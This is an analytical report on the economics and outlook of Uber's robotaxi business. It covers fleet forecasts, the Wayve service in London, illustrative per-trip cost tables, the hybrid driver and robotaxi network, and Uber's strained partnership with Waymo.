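The figure comes from Khosrowshahi's statement on the third-quarter results, which ABC Bourse printed in French. He said that about 700 fully autonomous vehicles should be in service on Uber by the end of the year, and more than 2,000 "d'ici 2027". That phrase normally means "by 2027", but this is unlikely here because the fleet would have to grow from about 700 to more than 2,000 overnight. Tessier writes "en 2027" (during 2027), which makes more sense. The safest reading is that Uber expects to pass 2,000 by the end of 2027.

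Both numbers are forecasts, so 700 is not a count of the cars on the road in early December. It also doesn't measure how much each car is used for Uber trips. The 700 could include a Zoox vehicle that spends most of the day carrying customers from Zoox's own app.

"Fully autonomous" is also ambiguous. If Uber means cars without a safety operator, the 700 exclude robotaxis that have one, and the total fleet is larger. If it means cars whose software can do all the driving, the 700 may include some with operators. The difference matters most in new cities, where developers usually start with operators on board.

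Seven hundred cars would average 100 per city across seven cities, or fewer than 50 across 15. In the second quarter, Uber had more than 14,000 drivers and couriers for every robotaxi it expects at the end of the year. A robotaxi can operate for far longer hours than most drivers work, but not nearly long enough to make up for that difference.

### London

A new city may add few cars to the fleet, as London shows. On 5 August 2026, Uber and Wayve announced that Wayve's cars had received private hire vehicle licences there. Khosrowshahi wrote that this was "paving the way for launch over the coming weeks".

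Passengers must book a private hire vehicle, which Londoners call a minicab, in advance and cannot hail one in the street. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licenses the company that takes the booking, the car and the driver separately. Wayve's new licences covered the cars but did not allow Wayve to run them driverless, and TechSpot reported that each of the 15 would have a safety operator. On its call with analysts the same day, Uber referred more loosely to "a permit in the UK", which listeners could easily have mistaken for permission to go driverless.

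Wayve can learn how its system handles real pickups and impatient passengers with operators on board, but there is still an operator to pay in every car.

If the 15 cars each worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, they would need 1,680 hours of operators' time a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. If each car made 15 trips a day, a plausible but invented figure, the fleet would make 225 trips a day in a city of about nine million people, so most Londoners who use Uber would never be offered one of these cars.

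It is unclear whether the public had begun taking these rides by early December. Uber's "coming weeks" implied a start in August or September, but a delay of a few months would not be unusual, as the Bay Area programme shows. Even if London opened on time, it would have added one city to Uber's total and at most 15 cars to its fleet. Those cars might not count towards the 700, depending on what Uber means by "fully autonomous".

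Removing the operators will be harder. Motional took about nine months to do this after joining the Uber app in Las Vegas in March. At the same pace, Wayve would remove its operators in May 2027 if its cars had joined in August. That is probably optimistic, because Motional had already spent years testing on the same streets with Uber, and London's streets are narrower and more irregular than the Strip. Wayve has the advantage of working in its home city, but it will need separate permission from the British authorities to carry passengers without an operator.

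### From 2,000 cars to 120,000

The fleet would have to almost quadruple every year for three years to grow from 2,000 robotaxis at the end of 2027 to the committed 120,000 by the end of 2030. Lucid's second contract could run until late 2034, and reaching 120,000 by then would take growth of about 80 per cent a year.

The known deals suggest the later date. The table is based on these assumptions: Lucid fills its orders evenly over their six-year periods; Rivian and Stellantis deliver their first cars by 2030; Uber takes up its full option on Rivian cars in 2030 and gets those cars from 2031; and Waabi's cars arrive after 2030, since it had no carmaker in April.

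| Source of cars | Delivered by the end of 2030 | Delivered later |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Gravity | 6,700 | 3,300 |
| Lucid Midsize | 8,300 | 16,700 |
| Rivian, first order | 10,000 | 0 |
| Rivian, option | 0 | 40,000 |
| Stellantis | 5,000 | 0 |
| Waabi | 0 | 25,000 |
| Other partners (estimated) | 0 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **30,000** | **90,000** |

On this schedule, only a quarter of the cars would arrive by the end of 2030, even if every carmaker delivered on time. The other 90,000 would have to arrive over about four years, or 22,500 a year. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Lucid's whole factory would make fewer than 12,000 cars a year.

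Uber expects its fleet to grow by only about 1,300 cars from all its partners in 2027, fewer than the roughly 1,700 Gravitys that Lucid alone would deliver that year at an even pace. The company evidently expects a slow start, which is sensible with a new car and a service that has yet to open. Deliveries would then have to speed up in later years to meet the schedule.

If Uber spread 120,000 robotaxis evenly over 15 cities, each would have 8,000, compared with about 100 today. If Rivian's 50,000 cars were divided evenly among the 25 cities it hopes to reach by 2031, each would get 2,000. At 2,000 per city, Uber would need 60 cities to reach 120,000. Each city would also need depots, chargers, permits, and software that can drive its streets without a safety operator, because hiring 120,000 operators would defeat the purpose.

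Finding enough passengers looks easier, at least across Uber as a whole. If each of the 120,000 cars made 20 trips a day, together they would provide 2.4 million daily trips, about 5 per cent of the trips and deliveries Uber handled per day in the third quarter of 2026. But the robotaxis would all be in a limited number of cities, where they would compete with human drivers and other robotaxi companies.

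Uber may never have 120,000 of these cars running at once. If a robotaxi lasts five years, those delivered before 2030 would wear out by the end of 2034. On the schedule in the table, Uber would then have about 96,000 in service, unless its partners also supplied replacements. A fleet of 30,000 at the end of 2030 would be a better sign that the plan was working than any total of commitments. To reach that size, the fleet would have to grow about two and a half times every year from 2027.

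## Can a robotaxi on Uber's network make money?

Khosrowshahi told investors in November 2025 that robotaxis on Uber were "not profitable today" and that he expected this to last "for a few years", according to Uber's transcript. A robotaxi has no driver to pay, but it brings other costs, many of which are the same on quiet days as on busy ones. Profit therefore depends heavily on how many paid trips each car makes.

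### The cost of the car

The car's cost per trip is the value it loses over its working life, divided by the number of trips it makes:

cost per trip = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ (trips per day × service days per year × years in service)

If a $75,000 car works 330 days a year for five years and makes 27 trips a day, it makes 44,550 trips, and its purchase price comes to about $1.68 per trip. At 10 trips a day, it makes 16,500 trips, and the price comes to about $4.55 per trip. Both figures cautiously assume the car is worth nothing after five years.

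The $75,000 comes from the range Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid in August, and he did not say whether it included the self-driving equipment. It could if he meant the Midsize, whose planned price of under $50,000 would leave more than $20,000 for the sensors, computer and backup systems. But Uber's first Lucids will be Gravitys, which may well cost more. At $100,000, roughly the Financial Times's estimate for a Gravity with Nuro's sensors, the cost would be $2.24 per trip at 27 trips a day. The extra $25,000 adds much less to the cost per trip than a fall from 27 trips a day to 10 would.

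The formula understates the cost per trip for busy cars, because a car that makes more trips wears out sooner. If an average trip is five miles and the car drives another three miles empty, a car making 27 trips a day would cover 216 miles a day and more than 350,000 miles in five years. If it lasted only 250,000 miles, it would need replacing after three and a half years and would cost $2.40 per trip. A car making 10 trips a day would cover 132,000 miles in five years, so it would probably not need replacing early.

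### The other costs

In August, Uber listed fleet operations, charging, financing and insurance among the things a robotaxi business needs, but did not say how much they cost. Its partners do not appear to have published their costs either. The estimates below are therefore rough assumptions for an American city, useful mainly for showing which costs matter most.

A car can make 27 trips a day only if most of them are short, so a $15 fare is a better test than the earlier $30 example. It is also close to Uber's worldwide average of about $14.60 per trip, based on third-quarter totals reported by secwatch.observer, though that average includes deliveries. If the $15 were split in the same proportions as the $30 fare, a human driver would get $9.50, Uber would get $2.50, $2 would go to insurance and card processing, and $1 would go to taxes.

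If Uber's fee and the other deductions stay the same, the robotaxi's owner gets the driver's $9.50 and has to cover these costs:

| Cost per trip | 27 trips a day, low costs | 27 trips a day, high costs | 10 trips a day, low costs | 10 trips a day, high costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $1.68 | $1.68 | $4.55 | $4.55 |
| Interest | $0.34 | $0.34 | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| Cleaning | $0.37 | $1.11 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
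| Depot | $0.37 | $0.93 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Remote staff | $0.56 | $2.22 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| Charging | $0.40 | $1.20 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Tyres and repairs | $0.50 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| **Total, rounded** | **$4.20** | **$8.70** | **$9.90** | **$19.40** |
| **Left from $9.50** | **$5.30** | **$0.80** | **−$0.40** | **−$9.90** |

The assumptions behind the table are:

- **Interest:** 8 per cent a year on half the purchase price, which is roughly the average debt over the car's life.
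- **Cleaning:** between one $10 clean a day and two $15 cleans.
- **Depot:** $10 to $25 per car for each day of service.
- **Remote staff:** workers who cost $30 an hour, each looking after between 10 and 40 cars that run 20 hours a day.
- **Charging:** one kilowatt-hour for every three miles, at 15 to 45 cents.
- **Tyres and repairs:** 6 to 15 cents a mile.

At 27 trips a day, remote staff account for the largest part of the gap between the low and high estimates. If the software needs help so often that one person can look after only ten cars, that help costs more per trip than the car does. Better software therefore saves money even after the safety operator has gone. A safety operator on board for 20 hours a day at the same $30 an hour would cost $600 a day, or about $22 per trip. That is more than the fare, so services like the one Wayve plans in London can't make money until the operators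 leave.

The table omits the fee for the driving software because the developers' prices are not public. What is left of the $9.50 has to cover that fee and the owner's profit. Without a software fee, the car would break even at about 11 trips a day with low costs and 24 with high costs. A fee of $2 per trip would raise these figures to about 14 and 34.

If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, insurers should eventually charge less to cover them, but they may charge more at first because they have little experience with new systems. An extra $1 per trip for insurance would turn the 80-cent surplus in the high-cost case into a loss.

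Human drivers also have to pay for their cars and fuel out of the $9.50, but they can drive cheaper cars than a $75,000 Lucid and use them for personal trips. That keeps the cost of driver-owned cars low even when they carry few passengers.

A robotaxi would earn less per trip outside rich countries. Uber reported that drivers and couriers earned more than $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the 300 million trips a week that Khosrowshahi mentioned in August, this comes to about $6.40 per trip or delivery. At $6.40 instead of $9.50, a robotaxi making 27 trips a day would have $2.20 left per trip with low costs and lose $2.30 with high costs. Cleaners and remote staff may cost less in those countries, but the car probably won't.

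The average also covers services with very different prices. Uber says a trip with Uber Black, its luxury service, costs passengers more than 15 times as much worldwide as a ride on the back of a motorbike. A robotaxi is much more likely to be profitable replacing the luxury car than replacing the motorbike, so robotaxis are a poor answer to the shortage of motorbike drivers that Uber reported in Brazil.

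### How busy the cars are

In August Khosrowshahi said that the number of daily trips per robotaxi on Uber was "often" between the mid-20s and low 30s, according to Uber's transcript. If that is typical, the cars make enough trips to cover the costs in the table, though if costs are high, little would be left to pay for software.

Twenty-seven trips a day is plausible but demanding. At one and a half trips an hour, including the drive to each pickup, a robotaxi would need 18 hours to make them. A human driver at the same pace would make 12 trips in an eight-hour shift. Thirty-two robotaxi trips would take more than 21 hours, leaving less than three for charging and cleaning, so a car that busy probably works where rides are short and pickups are close together.

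Most cars on Uber do far less. *A Record Number Of Uber Miles Are Happening In EVs* (Dnistran, 2026) reported that more than 424,000 drivers of electric vehicles completed 207.4 million Uber trips in the third quarter of 2026. That is about five trips per driver per day. Many drove part-time or for only part of the quarter, so the figure does not show how busy they are while working, but it does show that Uber needs much more from each robotaxi than it has needed from a driver's car.

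Khosrowshahi did not say how many cars or cities his range covered. "Often" also suggests that some cars do worse. Leaving out days when bad weather stopped the service, or when a car was in the workshop, could make a count look better. The 330 service days in the formula already allow for workshop days.

The more serious problem is that Uber still has very few robotaxis. A hundred robotaxis in a large city can take the trips that suit them best and leave the rest to thousands of drivers. The next thousand would have to drive longer to each pickup, work in quieter neighbourhoods and wait more. Uber's current figures are good evidence that a small fleet can stay busy, but weak evidence that a fleet of several thousand could do so in the same city.

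Uber also claims an advantage over robotaxi companies that use only their own apps. On Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said that, based on publicly available data, robotaxis on Uber made 30 per cent more trips per day than those on standalone apps and had better arrival times. If Uber's cars make 27 trips a day, a standalone car would make about 21. The $75,000 car would then cost $2.16 per trip on a standalone app, 48 cents more than on Uber.

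He did not name the rival services or explain how Uber adjusted for differences between cities. If Uber's cars were in one city and a competitor's in another, the gap between them may reflect the cities more than the apps. Income also depends on fares, not just the number of trips. A car that makes 20 trips at $18 each brings in $360, more than the $300 from 30 trips at $10 each.

The claim about waiting times has a similar weakness. Uber can offer a robotaxi when one is close by and send a human driver otherwise. The average wait for a robotaxi would then be short partly because human drivers take the trips for which a robotaxi would be slow to arrive. That is still good for passengers, but it doesn't show that the robotaxis are better placed. Independent figures for fares, waiting times and trips per car in the same city would be a much better test than Uber's own comparison.

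### Human drivers for the busy hours

Uber's best argument for its network is that human drivers can cover the busy hours, so a city needs fewer robotaxis and can keep them busier. In its August remarks, Uber called the use of each vehicle "sensitive to demand peaks and troughs". Uber calls an app that combines drivers and robotaxis a hybrid network.

Consider an invented city where passengers request 12,000 rides a day and each car can complete one and a half rides an hour:

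| Time of day | Hours | Rides requested per hour | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 6 | 150 | 100 |
| Ordinary hours | 14 | 450 | 300 |
| Evening peak | 4 | 1,200 | 800 |

A company with no human drivers needs 800 robotaxis to serve everyone in the evening. Of these, 500 are idle for most of the day and 700 are idle at night. Each car averages 15 trips per day and costs $3.03 per trip.

A hybrid network could have 300 robotaxis instead. They would be busy during ordinary hours and the evening, and could take turns charging at night. They would complete 9,000 rides, or 30 per car, and human drivers would cover the other 3,000 in the evening. Each car's cost would fall to about $1.52 per trip.

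The difference is even clearer for the last 500 cars, which the company without drivers buys to serve 3,000 evening rides. Each makes only six trips a day, so the car alone costs $7.58 per trip, and the total is nearly $16 even with the low estimates for the other costs. A human driver would do the same trip for $9.50. Drivers could therefore remain the cheaper way to serve the busiest hours, even if robotaxis become much cheaper than drivers on average.

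PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides* describes this as balancing "fixed and flexible supply". It also reports Uber's view that autonomy will arrive unevenly and grow slowly, so the hybrid network could be useful for a long time.

But a standalone company could run 300 cars instead of 800, keep them just as busy, and either turn away passengers in the evening or raise its prices until fewer people wanted a ride. Uber's advantage over such a company would then be reliability. A passenger who fails to get a robotaxi home on three Fridays in a row may stop opening the app, even when it has cars to spare. This matters less if she can easily use another app for one evening and come back the next day, and most people can do that very easily.

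The hybrid network also needs drivers who are available when Uber wants them. In the example, robotaxis take all the rides outside the evening, leaving drivers with only a quarter of the day's rides. Some drivers would like a four-hour evening shift, but others would need higher pay to keep a car for it. If Uber had to pay them $13 instead of $9.50 for each evening ride, the 3,000 rides would cost another $10,500 a day. That is about $1.17 for each of the 9,000 robotaxi rides, which is most of the $1.51 per ride that the smaller fleet saves on cars. Paying drivers more would still be cheaper than buying the extra 500 robotaxis, once the robotaxis' other costs are included.

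Driver shortages could disrupt this arrangement. Szumski is worried about shortages abroad and attributes them partly to high fuel prices. In the invented city, a shortage would mean buying some of the 500 cars that make six trips a day. Robotaxis would then be least profitable in the places where Uber most urgently needed them.

### New trips or the same ones?

A robotaxi is worth more to Uber if it brings in trips that would not otherwise have happened. If it only takes a $15 ride from a human driver, Uber collects the same $2.50 unless it has better terms with the robotaxi's owner than with the driver.

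In November 2025, Khosrowshahi said that Uber's business in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was growing more than twice as fast as in the rest of the United States, but that it was "too soon to tell" whether robotaxis were the cause, according to Uber's transcript. By February he was more confident, and described robotaxis as a "net positive" even in San Francisco, where they compete with Uber.

The more recent evidence from California is hard to interpret. Trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix grew faster in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, and Khosrowshahi presented this as a sign that Uber was doing well where robotaxis were common. But on the same call, Krishnamurthy attributed much of the growth in California to insurance savings that Uber had put back into the market. Uber's written remarks list Los Angeles and San Francisco among the American markets where its prices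 fell most. Lower prices are a simpler explanation for the extra trips than robotaxis on other companies' apps.

Robotaxis could still attract new customers, because some people want to try one and others may prefer to ride without a stranger. But curiosity fades, and growth after a launch may have other causes, since a city where Uber's trips were already growing quickly is an attractive place to launch. A fairer test would compare similar neighbourhoods inside and outside a robotaxi's service area, before and after the launch, with the same fares in both.

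### Services for robotaxi companies

Uber also tries to lower the cost of running each car by offering services to robotaxi companies through a business called Uber Autonomous Solutions. The services Uber described in August include fleet operations, financing, charging, insurance and help with policy, as well as finding passengers and sending cars to them. Khosrowshahi said in November 2025 that Uber had already set up a global network of fleet partners to clean and recharge robotaxis.

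These services make sense because several developers can share them. If a depot costs $800,000 a year and one developer has 100 cars there, it costs about $24 per car for each day of service. If three developers have 100 cars each, it costs about $8, which saves 60 cents per trip at 27 trips a day. A young developer entering its first city would also not have to find land, arrange an electricity supply and hire a night shift before it had any income.

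The savings will be smaller if each type of vehicle needs its own equipment. Zoox's robotaxi has little in common with a Lucid Gravity, so a mechanic trained on one may not be able to repair the other. Fleets that share chargers will also have to queue when they all need to charge after the morning rush. Uber's services lower the owner's costs only if Uber's fees are less than the owner would spend to do the same work.

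AV Labs, Uber's data-collection unit, addresses another cost, that of gathering driving data. Khosrowshahi said in August that developers were moving to end-to-end models, which need enormous amounts of data. Each developer normally has to send out its own cars to find rare events, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic. Uber wants to collect the data once and provide it to all its partners, according to the company's transcript.

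The unit's cars have robotaxi-grade sensors and can collect millions of miles of data a month. If 500 cars covered 2 million miles in a month, each would drive about 130 miles a day, which one driver could manage in a shift. Uber emphasises that varied situations are worth more than mileage. For example, one chaotic pickup outside a concert may be more useful for training a robotaxi than a thousand motorway miles. Uber also says its team can label and retrieve the situations that matter for ride-hailing.

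Sharing this data could help smaller developers remove safety operators sooner. By the estimate above, that would save them about $22 per trip, far more than any improvement in cleaning or charging. But developers place their cameras and lidar differently, so software trained on readings from Uber's cars may need adjustment before it works on another vehicle. Uber's approach is to record more data than any one partner needs, which Khosrowshahi called a "super set."

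Recordings of human drivers also don't show what happens after a particular developer's software makes a mistake, because a competent person would rarely be in that position. A robotaxi that stops slightly too far into a crossing, for instance, needs to have learned how to recover. Developers can practise such cases in simulation, but they still need to test their own cars. AV Labs can shorten that work but not replace it. Uber says it is not trying to build its own driving system again.

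### Paying for the losses

Khosrowshahi compared robotaxis to other services that lost money when Uber introduced them, including taxis, motorbikes and shared rides. He said Uber first pays to build up supply, and passengers then find the service more reliable and use it more. Meanwhile, profits from expensive services pay for the new ones, which he called a "barbell strategy". In August Uber reported that the premium trips its business customers increasingly choose brought in nearly twice the bookings of an ordinary UberX trip and four times the contribution profit (profit before shared costs such as head office).

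The comparison is only partly convincing. When Uber launched motorbike rides, it could lose money on bonuses for drivers who owned their own bikes. If the service failed, Uber could stop the bonuses, which is why Khosrowshahi could say that Uber could make such products profitable "tomorrow" if it wanted to. After a robotaxi promotion ends, the car keeps losing value and rent is still due on the depot, and Uber avoids those costs only where someone else has agreed to bear them.

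Uber can easily afford the losses at the present scale. If the 700 cars it expects at the end of 2026 each made 27 trips a day and lost $10 on every trip, a deliberately harsh assumption, they would lose about $62 million a year. Uber made $2.3 billion in adjusted operating income in the third quarter. With 30,000 cars, the same loss per trip would cost about $2.7 billion a year. The cars need to become profitable, or at least lose much less, before the fleet grows that large.

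In February 2026 Khosrowshahi told investors that the deals Uber was signing would have "healthy economics", meaning a profit, at scale and at current fares. He also described the margins "we're getting now" as good and positive, according to Uber. This seems to contradict his statement three months earlier that robotaxis were losing money. He was probably referring to the terms of the new deals rather than the service as a whole, since he also said on the February call that new products start with lower margins.

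His forecast depends on fares staying where they are. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all have their own apps and could use any savings from removing drivers to charge less. If competition cut the $15 fare to $13.50 and the owner bore the whole cut, the owner would have $8 per trip instead of $9.50. At 27 trips a day, the owner would still have $3.80 left per trip if costs were low, but would lose 70 cents per trip if costs were high, before paying for the software.

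## Why would robotaxi companies share their fares with Uber?

Uber's plan depends on robotaxi companies letting it sell their rides. These companies could instead sell rides through their own apps and keep the share of the fare that Uber would take. Waymo already does this in most of its cities, Tesla does it everywhere it operates, and Zoox sells rides through both its own app and Uber's. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas told the Financial Times that the medium-term problem for Uber's investors was "why this industry doesn't ultimately go direct to consumer".

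### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo leads the American market. In November 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Most of those trips were in California, where *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulator data to count 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week.

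Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes for each city, but Bloomberg has estimated them. The table uses its estimates for the larger fleets, as reproduced by Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*

| City | Waymo's cars, September 2026 | Bookable through Uber? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | No |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | No |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | No, since mid-2026 |
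| Austin | Over 300 | Only through Uber |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Only through Uber |
| Miami | Over 200 | No |
| Nashville | Over 100 | No |
| Dallas | 100 | No |

Waymo has more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta, about an eighth of its fleet. Uber expects to have about 700 robotaxis on its app at the end of 2026. That number probably includes those Waymo cars, which would make up more than two-thirds of it. Uber therefore depends on Waymo far more than Waymo depends on Uber.

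The gap in size could widen. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September to help fund its expansion. Its fleet targets may be too optimistic, since in November it was not much more than halfway to another of its goals for the end of 2026, a million paid rides a week in 17 cities. But even if it had only 10,000 cars by the end of 2027, that would be about five times as many as Uber expects to have on its app.

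Tesla opened a limited service in Austin in June 2025, days before Waymo's cars began carrying Uber passengers in Atlanta, according to AP News' *Waymo's robotaxis to start carrying passengers in Atlanta, expanding Uber partnership* (2025). Uber and Tesla held talks, but Khosrowshahi said they failed because Tesla wanted to "build it alone". Tesla doesn't have to share its fares with a software developer or booking app, but it must find all its own passengers.

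Zoox has joined Uber in Las Vegas but plans to keep its own app in every city where it operates. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that Zoox had just been approved to expand its service. Reliable counts of Tesla's and Zoox's cars and weekly rides are harder to find than Waymo's.

### The Austin and Atlanta agreement

Uber and Waymo announced in September 2024 that Waymo's cars would be available in Austin and Atlanta "only on the Uber app". Fortune (2025) reported that when the Austin service opened in March 2025, Waymo already sold rides through its own app in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Atlanta service opened in June.

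Uber sends the cars to passengers, cleans them and repairs them. Waymo tests and runs the driving software, and provides roadside assistance and rider support, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024). Their agreement also stops Uber from offering other developers' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo has given notice that it will end its exclusivity with Uber in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 by opening its own app in both cities. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that an Uber spokesperson confirmed this in July 2026. Waymo's cars will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Passengers should therefore be able to book a Waymo through either app for at least four months.

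It is unclear what will happen after May 2028. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (Huang, 2026) reports that Waymo is considering leaving Uber altogether. The contract already covers 2027, so Khosrowshahi's August prediction that the partnership would continue that year is little guide to whether the companies will renew it.

Phoenix is a discouraging precedent for Uber. Waymo took its cars off Uber's app there in mid-2026 but still has more than 500 in the city. Uber had left Phoenix off its November 2025 list of launches, though Waymo's cars were still on its app at the time. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026) describes the service as a three-year pilot.

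Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave a reason for the change in a November interview. She called booking through a partner "a little bit of a crapshoot", because passengers don't know whether they will get a Waymo. Someone who uses Waymo's app in San Francisco and then flies to Austin has to order an ordinary Uber and hope a Waymo comes. Slashdot reported that Mawakana also said it was important for Waymo to have its own relationship with riders. The uncertainty is a drawback for passengers, but a direct relationship also benefits Waymo, because a passenger who opens its app first may never compare its price with Uber's.

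The two companies have also quarrelled over how to run the service. Waymo complained about the routes Uber planned and how clean the cars were, while Uber complained about limits on how it could use them, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Such disputes are likely when one company drives the cars and another dispatches and cleans them.

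Uber and Waymo also disagree about regulation, which could affect whether developers need Uber. In New Jersey, Uber proposed requiring human drivers to make at least 85 per cent of the trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. Uber could easily meet that requirement. Waymo's app has no human drivers, so Waymo would probably have to join a platform such as Uber to operate there. Waymo favours high permit fees for new robotaxi operators, which it could afford more easily than most of Uber's younger partners.

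### How much does Uber keep?

The Financial Times reported that Uber's take rate rose from about 23 to 30 per cent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, and described the company as squeezing more out of its drivers. Uber responded that its US rate is below 20 per cent after insurance and incentives, so the two figures measure different things.

Part of the increase probably came from accounting. At the end of 2025 Uber still counted British drivers' pay as revenue, and judging from Uber's transcript, this added about four points to the rate. If Uber did not count that pay as revenue in 2020, the underlying rise over the five years was closer to three points than seven.

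Robotaxi developers care more about the share Uber would take of their own fares, which it has not disclosed. The share it takes from human drivers is a poor guide because Uber does different work for robotaxis. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber pays for cleaning and repairs that a driver would normally pay for, so it could take a larger share of the fare there and still earn less.

Waymo has an interest in making Uber's fees look high. At a hearing in Washington, DC, in July, Uber's representative said that drivers spend their earnings in the city while robotaxi profits go elsewhere. Waymo's representative replied that companies at the same table controlled drivers' earnings and kept a significant part of them (Denning, 2026, *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!*). The reply was fair, although drivers earn nothing from rides on Waymo's own app.

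### When is Uber's share worth paying?

Neel Mehta, a partner at the investment firm G2 Capital, told the Financial Times that Uber's offer to keep robotaxis busier made sense, but he questioned whether the economics would still be attractive after Uber took its cut. That depends on how many extra trips Uber can bring.

On the $15 fare used earlier, the robotaxi's owner gets $12 without Uber, or $9.50 if Uber keeps $2.50. Each trip also costs the owner perhaps $2 for charging, tyres and repairs. These figures are illustrative because the real terms are secret.

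| How the owner sells rides | Trips per day | Left per trip after trip costs | Left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own app only | 20 | $10.00 | $200 |
| Uber only | 26 | $7.50 | $195 |
| Own app first, Uber for spare time | 20 + 6 | $10.00 and $7.50 | $245 |

The Uber-only car makes 30 per cent more trips than a car on its owner's app, which is the advantage Uber claims, but still earns slightly less. An owner with its own app also has to pay for advertising and customer support, so the two choices are roughly equal. Selling through both apps is clearly better than either, as long as Uber's passengers would not have used the developer's app anyway.

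Uber could make its offer more attractive by taking less of each fare. If it kept $1 per trip instead of $2.50, the Uber-only car would earn its owner $234 a day, but Uber would make only $26 a day from it instead of $65.

Uber's 30 per cent advantage may also be smaller in Waymo's best cities. California's September figures work out to about 51,000 Waymo rides a day, or about 24 for each of the roughly 2,100 cars Bloomberg estimated it had in San Francisco and Los Angeles. That is close to the low end of what Khosrowshahi reports for robotaxis on Uber. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. More customers could reduce those empty miles by making the next pickup closer, but Waymo can also attract more customers itself.

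Waymo does not seem to be short of passengers. When it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, tens of thousands of people had already signed up for access, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A company with a waiting list has little reason to pay for more passengers until it has more cars.

If a small developer enters a city with 20 cars and its own app, most people who try the app will find no car nearby and may delete it. On Uber, the same people get a human driver, and Uber can offer them the robotaxi another day. The developer also avoids paying to advertise a service that only a few hundred people a day can use. Mawakana gave the same reason for Waymo's early partnerships, saying Waymo "didn't have the scale" at the time.

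Her account suggests that developers need Uber most when they are small and can leave once they have grown. This helps explain why Uber is putting up its own money. Lucid is making its Gravity robotaxi only for Uber's service, so Nuro could not simply move those cars to its own app. Uber's shares in developers also give it some protection, since it would own part of a company that no longer needed it. But a small stake would not let Uber stop that company from opening an app.

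### Are robotaxis like AI models?

Uber argues that the robotaxi market will develop as the AI market has. A few years ago, many people expected one foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that others build products on, to dominate. Instead, several strong models emerged, including some that anyone can download. In its August remarks, Uber pointed out that many applications choose among models for each task, and that the companies behind the models sell them both directly and through other companies' platforms. Uber expects robotaxi developers to sell rides both directly and through platforms such as its own, with different developers doing best in different places.

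Uber is probably right that there will be several developers. Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Avride and WeRide all have robotaxis in service. Nvidia has also released a driving model, Alpamayo, that other companies can download and adapt, which should make it easier for new developers to start.

But passengers need a choice of robotaxis in their own city, which is much rarer. Las Vegas is the only American city where Uber is known to offer driverless cars from two developers. In San Francisco it doesn't yet offer any to the public, and in Austin and Atlanta its agreement with Waymo rules out a second supplier until 2028.

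Changing suppliers is also much harder for Uber than for a software company that uses another company's AI model. The software company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. If Waymo took its 300 cars out of Austin, Uber would need another developer with 300 cars, the necessary permits and software that could already drive there. Replacing Waymo could take years. Uber therefore has much less bargaining power over a robotaxi developer than the software company has over the maker of its AI model.

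The analogy also fails at busy times. An AI company with enough computers can serve its own app and other companies' apps at once, but a robotaxi can usually serve only one booking at a time. If Waymo sends a car to an Uber customer on a Friday evening, its own customers can't use that car. Developers with their own apps will therefore be most willing to offer cars to Uber when demand is low, which is also when Uber has plenty of human drivers waiting.

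Uber acknowledged part of this problem. It wrote that robotaxis, unlike AI models, are physical and regulated and have to be deployed one market at a time, which makes its own services, such as charging and fleet operations, more important. Developers need somebody to clean and charge their cars, but it doesn't have to be Uber. Waymo also uses Lyft and specialist fleet companies for parts of this work, and can hire them without handing over its customers.

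Khosrowshahi told analysts that the slow deployment of robotaxis gave Uber time to develop other partners and create competition with "attractive commercials", meaning good terms for Uber. He said people estimated that AI had already taken 20 per cent of searches, while robotaxis were making only hundreds of thousands of trips a week, against Uber's 300 million trips and deliveries. If Uber has three capable suppliers in Austin by 2028, losing Waymo will hurt it much less.

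Uber's comparison with travel is more useful than its comparison with AI. Hotels sell rooms on their own websites and also pay booking sites to fill rooms that would otherwise be empty. Zoox's arrangement looks much like this. But a booking site loses little when one of a large city's hundreds of hotels leaves, whereas if a city has only two or three robotaxi developers, each can demand better terms from Uber.

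### Who is winning passengers in San Francisco?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 16 per cent of the San Francisco market and Uber had 62 per cent, according to figures from the data company YipitData cited by the Financial Times. Across all the places where it operated, Waymo had about 7 per cent. YipitData typically bases such estimates on samples of consumers' card payments and emailed receipts. The Financial Times did not explain whether the figures were shares of trips or of spending, which would differ if one company charged more per ride.

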